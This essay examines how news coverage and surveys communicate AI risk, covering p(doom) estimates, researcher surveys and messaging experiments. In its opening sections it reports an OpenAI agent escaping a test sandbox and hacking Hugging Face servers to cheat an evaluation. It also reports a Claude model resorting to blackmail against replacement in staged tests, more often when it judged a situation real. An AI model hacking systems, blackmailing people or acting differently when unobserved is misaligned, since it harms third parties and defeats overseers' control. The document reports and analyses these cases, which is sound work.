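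Several news headlines were more informative. The full headline of *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) also mentions the secure test environment, the victim and the aim of cheating on an evaluation. The full headline of *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out* (Toohey, 2026) conveys in just 13 words that the models were taking a test and that the company they hacked was real. By contrast, *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) leaves the test out of its headline and calls Hugging Face a rival, as though one company's AI had attacked a competitor.

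Many headlines said the agent had gone "rogue", and experts disagreed about the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected it because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought it fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals. He also pointed out that hacking another company was not an acceptable way to complete the task.

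A reader cannot tell from the headline which meaning the writer intended. Someone who pictures a machine rebelling against its makers has misunderstood the event. But it would also be wrong to think the agent merely followed orders, because OpenAI had not asked it to attack Hugging Face.

Early reports described limited damage, but the facts that emerged later were worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. A security alert had reached OpenAI in June, and staff had decided they did not need to stop the test. A calm, accurate headline in July could therefore still have made the incident seem milder than it was.

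### What the missing words change

The word "simulated" matters because it tells readers that nobody was hurt. Simulated results can still be meaningful. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests, and a company has good reason to look for dangerous behaviour before anyone gives a model real power. The Hugging Face breach gives that view some support, since models there broke rules in the real world to reach a goal. But they were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being replaced, so the breach does not confirm the blackmail results in particular.

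Anthropic's figures also give a reason not to ignore staged tests. According to the source list for Spartz's video, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5 percent of cases when it judged the situation to be a test and in 55 percent when it judged it to be real. A headline that leaves out "simulated" misinforms people about what happened, but readers who dismiss the result because it was simulated may underestimate what the model would do outside a test.

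Percentages should also be reported with the conditions that produced them. Huxiu made this complaint about the 96 percent blackmail rate, which fell to 37 percent when researchers told the model not to use personal affairs as leverage. Both rates are worrying for a system that is supposed to follow instructions, but they don't estimate how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use.

Reporting how often something happens can make a story more alarming. The word "unprecedented" suggests that the Hugging Face breach was a one-off. Kahn and Forlini reported that the same unreleased model had escaped from isolated environments in other tests, though without breaking into another company. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A headline that mentioned those cases would have been more accurate and more alarming.

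Leaving out who set up a test hides the people who could have acted differently. It makes the model in the blackmail experiment look more spontaneous than it was, and makes OpenAI look less responsible in the Hugging Face case. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor of public policy, told Scientific American that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Readers who learn only that an AI went rogue may conclude that the danger comes entirely from the technology and overlook remedies such as better isolation and monitoring.

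The Upworthy tests give little support to the fear that qualifications reduce clicks. Longer headlines drew more clicks, and so did simpler ones, so adding a plain phrase such as "in a test" might not reduce them. Readers who want credible information may even prefer a headline that sounds less manipulative. But Upworthy wrote its long headlines to tease readers, not to qualify a claim, so a fair test would have to compare AI headlines that differ only in the qualification.

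## What does "a 10% chance of extinction" mean, and what do audiences hear?

When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's resignation thread and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, he was reporting his degree of belief, not a frequency observed in past cases. His p(doom) means roughly that he thinks the event is more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls.

### A forecast that nobody can score

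A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain is also judging a single day, but people can check her record. If it rains on about a tenth of the days for which she said 10 percent, her forecasts deserve some trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied a similar check to forecasts by experts on politics and economics. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the forecaster must predict something measurable, set a deadline, and then wait for the result.

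Waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction and survival is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1 percent. The first expects humanity to survive with probability 0.90 and the second with 0.99, so ten years without extinction would favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

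Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to 10 percent of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones. According to Harford, these forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. But skill at predicting accidents may not extend to predicting something that has never happened.

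Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no established field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton more or less agrees, though he gives estimates himself. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### Similar numbers, different claims

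The best-known estimates look close together, but they are not estimates of the same thing. This is how Axios reported four of them:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

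Amodei gives the highest figure but the vaguest outcome, and Axios elsewhere reports his estimate as 10 to 25 percent. Some people count the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control as doom even if humanity survives. Someone who expects machines to take over but keep people alive could therefore have a high p(doom) and a low estimate of extinction. At the extremes, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

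The deadline matters as much as the outcome. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance within ten years means about 1.05 percent a year, while a 10 percent chance by 2100 means about 0.14 percent a year. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure "sounds scientific" but has no data behind it. But she gives his deadline as 2030, when he had said "within the next decade", and the earlier deadline would more than double the yearly risk.

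Estimates also depend on conditions that reports often leave out. GDN Online reported that Hubinger's estimate applies to future AI that improves itself, not to existing models. Other estimates assume that someone will build a very advanced AI. If a researcher gives extinction a 10 percent chance on that assumption, but sees only a 50 percent chance that anyone builds such a system this century, their estimate for the century should be about 5 percent.

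### Do half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk?

Campaigners often support individual estimates with a survey. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people. It reports that 48 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". When shortened, this becomes the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk of extinction.

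AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent the survey to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and about 17 percent took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 559 people answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, so 48 percent is roughly 268 researchers. The median, or middle answer, was 5 percent. The mean was 14 percent because a few very high answers pulled it up. A headline could accurately use the 48 percent, the median or the mean, but each would leave a very different impression.

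Another result from the same survey fits the slogan. AI Impacts asked 162 respondents how likely it was that humans would be unable to control advanced AI, causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them answered 10 percent or more. With so few respondents, chance alone could move that share by about eight percentage points either way.

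AI Impacts gave different questions to random subsets of its respondents in order to ask more questions, so a small number of answers doesn't mean that most people refused to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes that in 2023 an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part, and heard from 2,778. It asked about the worst outcomes in four ways:

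| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that beat humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

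The median answer to the last question was twice as high as when the question named no cause. Yet losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. But the doubling exaggerates the difference, because many people chose round numbers such as 5 and 10. The share answering at least 10 percent rose only from 47 to 51 percent, which was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Chance could produce a gap of that size, although the medians differed in the same way in 2022.

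*Gizmodo* reported the survey under the headline "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction." The headline presents the median of thousands of conflicting guesses as a joint finding, and it leaves out disempowerment. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other disasters.

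Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI catastrophe. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried people volunteering in large numbers. It also means that some of these expert estimates come from people who had barely considered the subject.

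Other ways of asking produce much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. In one test, Karger's team showed respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format.

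Grace doubts that the result undermines her survey. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would probably have typed 0 or 1. Nobody seems to have repeated the test, and the lightning example may also have lowered the answers. Even so, an estimate that can change this much with the format of the question is very different from a measurement.

### What the newer surveys found

The most recent expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median estimate was 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030,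 the median estimates were 5 and 10 percent.

Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so an expert's estimate for extinction alone cannot be higher. Hubinger gave more than 10 percent for a worse outcome within ten years, so his figure is well above the typical expert's. But the experts answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and some might give a higher number now.

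In April 2026, *Nature* reported that only 3 percent of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. The number comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which uses survey answers that a team at University College London collected in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited. The paper's 7.6 percent response rate matches the number who started the survey, whether or not they finished.

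O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for misuse and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Alignment and control (4.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) were separate categories. Some answers belonged to more than one category, so the percentages can't simply be added, but a broader definition of existential risk would have raised its share above 3.4 percent.

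Several headlines dropped the word "most". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) implies that the other 97 percent don't worry about it. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Ananya Karanam, a member of the London team, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that, because people could name only one worry, and someone whose greatest worry is cancer may also worry about heart disease.

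A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, while 86 percent of those who rated a list of dangers said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Members of the public also separate likelihood from priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies in the United States and China, in which people said the chance of extinction would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it became the highest priority.

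The 3 percent result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It suggests how readily extinction comes to their minds, while the 10 percent result suggests what they consider possible when asked directly.

### A thought experiment or a safety alarm

Axios wrote during the week of Coxon's resignation that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". People outside the laboratory hear the same words as a safety alarm. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe.

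The insiders' reading has something to it, because two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent confident that advanced AI will be easy to control, in which case she sees no danger, and 20 percent confident that it will be hard, in which case she expects a catastrophe half of the time. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10 percent. She doesn't think that the danger is 10 percent in either case. One convincing discovery about control could move her estimate to zero or to 50 percent. An engineer who has watched one in ten engines fail over thousands of tests would also say 10 percent, but one more test would hardly change his mind.

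People who discuss AI risk among themselves usually understand this. Valentine (2026) writes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that to them, a 20 percent chance of everyone dying means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible".

Valentine nevertheless thinks the public is right to hear more than that. Most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from well-understood procedures. When an expert gives a number on their own subject, listeners reasonably assume it came from one too. He compares the expert to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

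Apart from the statistics, the aircraft comparison is also fair in that people expect the maker of a dangerous product to show that it is safe. Hubinger said that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. An aircraft maker that could only guess at its failure rate would not get permission to fly. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because Boeing's safety chief would have test results and accident records, and Hubinger has neither for superintelligence.

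Some people reply that 10 percent is alarming on either reading. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is very uncertain about the size of the risk but supports safety research because the stakes are so high. Multiplying by the world's population, he calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, a 1 percent chance would still mean more than 80 million expected deaths. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that caution is justified without a precise p(doom), because nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive superintelligence.

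This reply works against people who find uncertainty reassuring, since someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should not point it at anyone. But multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion people gives a number that is also a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 20 million, the expected number of deaths would be about 400, and Karger's test suggests that some people's answers can fall in that range. Anyone making the argument therefore needs evidence about AI that gives some reason to think the danger is not vanishingly small.

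Harford objects that even a correct number might not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still missed the laptop and the games console. A p(doom) has the same defect because it does not distinguish a terrorist with an AI-designed virus from a machine that escapes its makers, and these call for different precautions. Grace answers that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than unspoken ones. The two positions are compatible if people treat the number as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

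### Numbers, words and ranges

Replacing the number with words would avoid false precision, but people disagree about what the words mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked members of the public to put numbers on terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely" in sentences from climate reports. The answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions and varied with people's views on climate change. The researchers recommended giving the words and the numbers together. If people interpret these terms similarly when they hear about AI, an expert who calls extinction "unlikely" may give some listeners a higher estimate than the expert's own.

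The label can also change how alarming a number looks. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard talk to choose between labeled ranges of probability. An estimate just above 10 percent fell in the 5 to 20 percent range, which was labeled "unlikely". Hubinger's figure would sound much less alarming in a headline that used that word.

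Admitting uncertainty may reduce the public's trust less than experts might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

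Those results give some support to saying "10 to 20 percent" rather than "15 percent", but the experiments were about quantities that statisticians can measure. A range around an immigration figure usually reflects known sources of error, while Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is a gut feeling. Readers could easily mistake his range for a margin of error and trust it too much.

Valentine considers four ways for an expert to be more honest: explain that no good models exist and then give a number, describe the risk in words instead, quote a survey of researchers, or decline to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high. He thinks the full explanation works but is usually lost when the expert is quoted out of context. So the qualification needs to be part of the phrase that people will quote.

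Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* shows how this might work. After those words the headline gives a ten-year deadline and attributes the claim to an Anthropic safety researcher. The deadline and the source are right, but the headline merges two of Hubinger's sentences. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and then, separately, how likely he thinks it is. A 10 percent chance that AI *could* do it is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it *will*. The headline also opens with the number as if it were a known fact. A better version would be:

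> Anthropic safety researcher's personal guess: more than 10% chance AI kills everyone within a decade

This wording is shorter, and an editor who cuts it from the end will lose the deadline before the warning that the number is a guess. Hinton calls these numbers guesses, including his own, and "estimate" can also mean a calculated figure. Hubinger might still prefer "estimate" because it better respects the thought he has given the subject.

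## Do catastrophe messages change what people believe about AI?

Reading about AI extinction makes people take the idea somewhat more seriously, and in the largest experiments so far it did not make them worry less about immediate harms. Most of the changes are small, and researchers have nearly always measured them straight after the message.

### The claim that doom is a distraction

The distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms, is older than ChatGPT. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that books such as Bostrom's contain "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. These stories make the subject easy to talk about, whether or not it poses the greatest risk.

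The objection that catastrophe talk distracts from AI's present harms became standard in 2023. Two weeks after Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems. In June, Nature's editors argued that doomsday talk encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating it and lets a few executives dominate the conversation. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing company laboratories of using pseudoscience to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender was still making the argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

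These critics are concerned about different audiences. Hanna and Bender focus mainly on regulators, though they also warn the public. The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame technology leaders, and the reporters who invite their predictions, for drawing the public's attention away from present problems. A survey experiment can test whether a warning distracts its readers, but not how it affects a regulator's agenda.

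The hypothesis also needs a causal chain, which its supporters often leave out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the proposed links one at a time. One claim is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment, without either causing the other. Even if the talk did bring in money, supporters would still have to show that the money made people neglect discrimination or job loss. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they are abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms.

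### Testing it on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with participants from Prolific, which recruits people for online research. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

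Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in similar prose.

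Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome, but the question asked how likely AI was to cause it *or* be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this combined several ideas, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

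The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, meaning how much higher or lower the average rating was than in the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
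| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

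The extinction headlines clearly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They don't appear to have distracted people from immediate harms. Distraction would make the effects in the last seven rows negative, but six are positive, and the only one that passes the adjusted test is an increase. Reading about extinction may make people see AI as more dangerous in general.

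The one negative result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The third experiment showed a slight increase instead. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the estimate is compatible with a fall of 0.2 points on the ten-point scale but hardly with one of 0.4. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated a single statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might explain why the results differed, or the fall may have been a fluke.

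Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. High initial concern about immediate harms can't explain why the headlines didn't reduce it, because high ratings have plenty of room to fall.

A more serious limitation is that participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. They could give job loss and extinction a 9 each, but attention is limited, so a person who worries about both may still read, talk or write to a politician about only one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which comes closer to measuring priorities, but their main analysis relies on the ratings. They also didn't test messages telling people to stop worrying about biased algorithms because extinction matters more, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against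 AI Existential Risk* describes as the sort most likely to distract.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Another survey gives the result some indirect support. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence, for the website Clearer Thinking (*Study Report*). People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. This is evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It doesn't show that raising one concern raises the rest, since some people may generally be more anxious or more suspicious of technology.

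### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

A person can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a newspaper that assigns a reporter to cover extinction has one fewer to investigate facial recognition. Legislative committees can hold only so many hearings, and foundations have limited budgets. Distraction could therefore occur in institutions even if it didn't occur in individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

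The evidence from after the 2023 warnings is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so concern about extinction had not displaced them. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group so far. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said that other international and national forums were better places to deal with present harms. Testing the hypothesis would require knowing how the order, the grant and the summit would have looked without the warnings, which nobody knows.

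Extinction probably didn't displace much other AI coverage before late 2024, because it appeared in only about 3 percent of the English-language AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. Extinction stories could still have distracted readers from discrimination if they ran on the front page and discrimination stories ran further back, which a count of articles might not show.

### How far one message moves people

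Experiments on catastrophe messages began when the subject was new to most people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, from March 2023, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The Observatory is an advocacy group that wants more people to know about existential risk. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one news item, and then estimated it again. The items included a video of Elon Musk titled "LAST WARNING" and a 500-word explainer from Vox. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

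The Observatory also asked people to name three events that might cause extinction. After seeing the item, between 26 and 64 percent, depending on the survey, ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. But there was no control group, and someone who has just watched a video about AI will have AI in mind when asked this question, so part of the change may reflect that rather than a change in belief.

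The survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk has the same problem. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience on 11 March 2026, before and after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the floor. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it.

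The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour with one advocate is weak grounds for that much more confidence, even if the hour includes objections.

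People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When estimating the probability, they were also told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. They reported their prior knowledge only at the end of the survey, so some may have judged it by how much of the talk was new to them. The pattern among newcomers is plausible, but the groups had only 15 and 10 people, so it needs a larger test with a control group.

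Clearer Thinking's study randomised what people read. Travis M. gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI, and gave another 203 the same definitions plus longer descriptions with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible extinction of all life on Earth. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 concerns.

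Travis M. concluded that detail and vividness do little to increase concern, but the result supports only a weaker conclusion. An effect of 0.14 points is half the largest that Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same length, and a study of 403 people can easily miss an effect that small. The figure is also an average over all 16 concerns, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe. Finally, both groups learned of every concern, so the experiment compared a short warning with a long one and had no group that received no warning.

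The effect is larger when people who read a warning are compared with people who read none. A 2025 study in *Science Communication* made this comparison using a survey of about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of around 400 words on the benefits of AI, some read one on its risks, and a control group saw only a definition of AI. All then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the one on risks lowered it by 0.80.

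Readers of the risk article also became less confident that science can overcome almost any problem, and somewhat more supportive of federal regulation. The article's topics included serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment shows the effect of bad news about AI in general. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article and was not screened this way. The groups that read articles may therefore have been more attentive or more interested from the start, and a casual reader would probably have changed less.

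An earlier experiment in the same journal did mention extinction, but only in a one-sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who saw no message. The later study's researchers suspected that one sentence was too little to change many minds. An article also has room for reasons, which can change what readers believe as well as what they focus on.

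Tone makes some difference too. Johanna Roniger ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She found that a purely frightening article raised perceived risk more than a hopeful one, although readers found the frightening article less credible.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings drew attention partly because both men had worked on the technology. If insiders are also more persuasive, the same sentence should change more minds when readers believe it comes from an AI company's researcher.

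The experiment that best isolates the messenger's effect is about electricity use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to +100, the bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The good news raised it by about 20 points from either source. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge.

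This may underestimate how much the speaker matters in warnings about extinction. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups read claims backed by scientific authority. People can also measure electricity consumption, whereas a reader who sees a 10 percent estimate of extinction has no data to check and has to judge it mostly by who is speaking.

The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 Americans in its second round, in April 2023. According to its summary, items from *The Economist*, CNN and CNBC tended to increase awareness and concern more than items from Fox News. The difference could reflect greater trust in those outlets, but the items also differed in content. Two articles from the same magazine, *Time*, suggest that content mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down raised the average extinction estimate by 11 percentage points,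 while a piece by Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author raised it by about 4.

The same difficulty arises in a survey of 111 AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned each expert one of four passages and asked about their beliefs before and after reading it. The passages were by Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist; Bill Joy, a technologist; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; and a journalist at *Wired*. This comes close to comparing an insider with outsiders, but the passages made different arguments, and the one from *Wired* did not mention existential risk, so a difference in reactions could come from the argument or from the author.

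None of these experiments compared how people respond to the same catastrophe claim when it comes from an industry insider, an outside scientist or a journalist. Insiders might be more persuasive because they know things that outsiders don't, and those who have resigned have given something up. But readers may suspect an employee of advertising the product's power, and they may not think highly of the profession either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general.

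### One exposure, measured at once

Participants in most of these studies saw one message or one batch of headlines and answered questions immediately. In ordinary life, people hear many messages over months, choose which to read, and come across replies to them. An experiment may overstate a warning's effect because participants have to look at it and hear no one disagree. It may also understate the effect of a week of headlines, especially once friends start talking about them.

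Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment eight months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so many people in the control group had presumably come across warnings already. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. The first headline a person ever saw about AI extinction may have had a bigger effect.

Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. Someone who reads five headlines about extinction and then rates whether AI could cause extinction can easily see the connection. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because only the people who saw those headlines get the hint. Asking the same question twice makes the problem worse, as at Harvard, where the audience had just spent an hour with the speaker.

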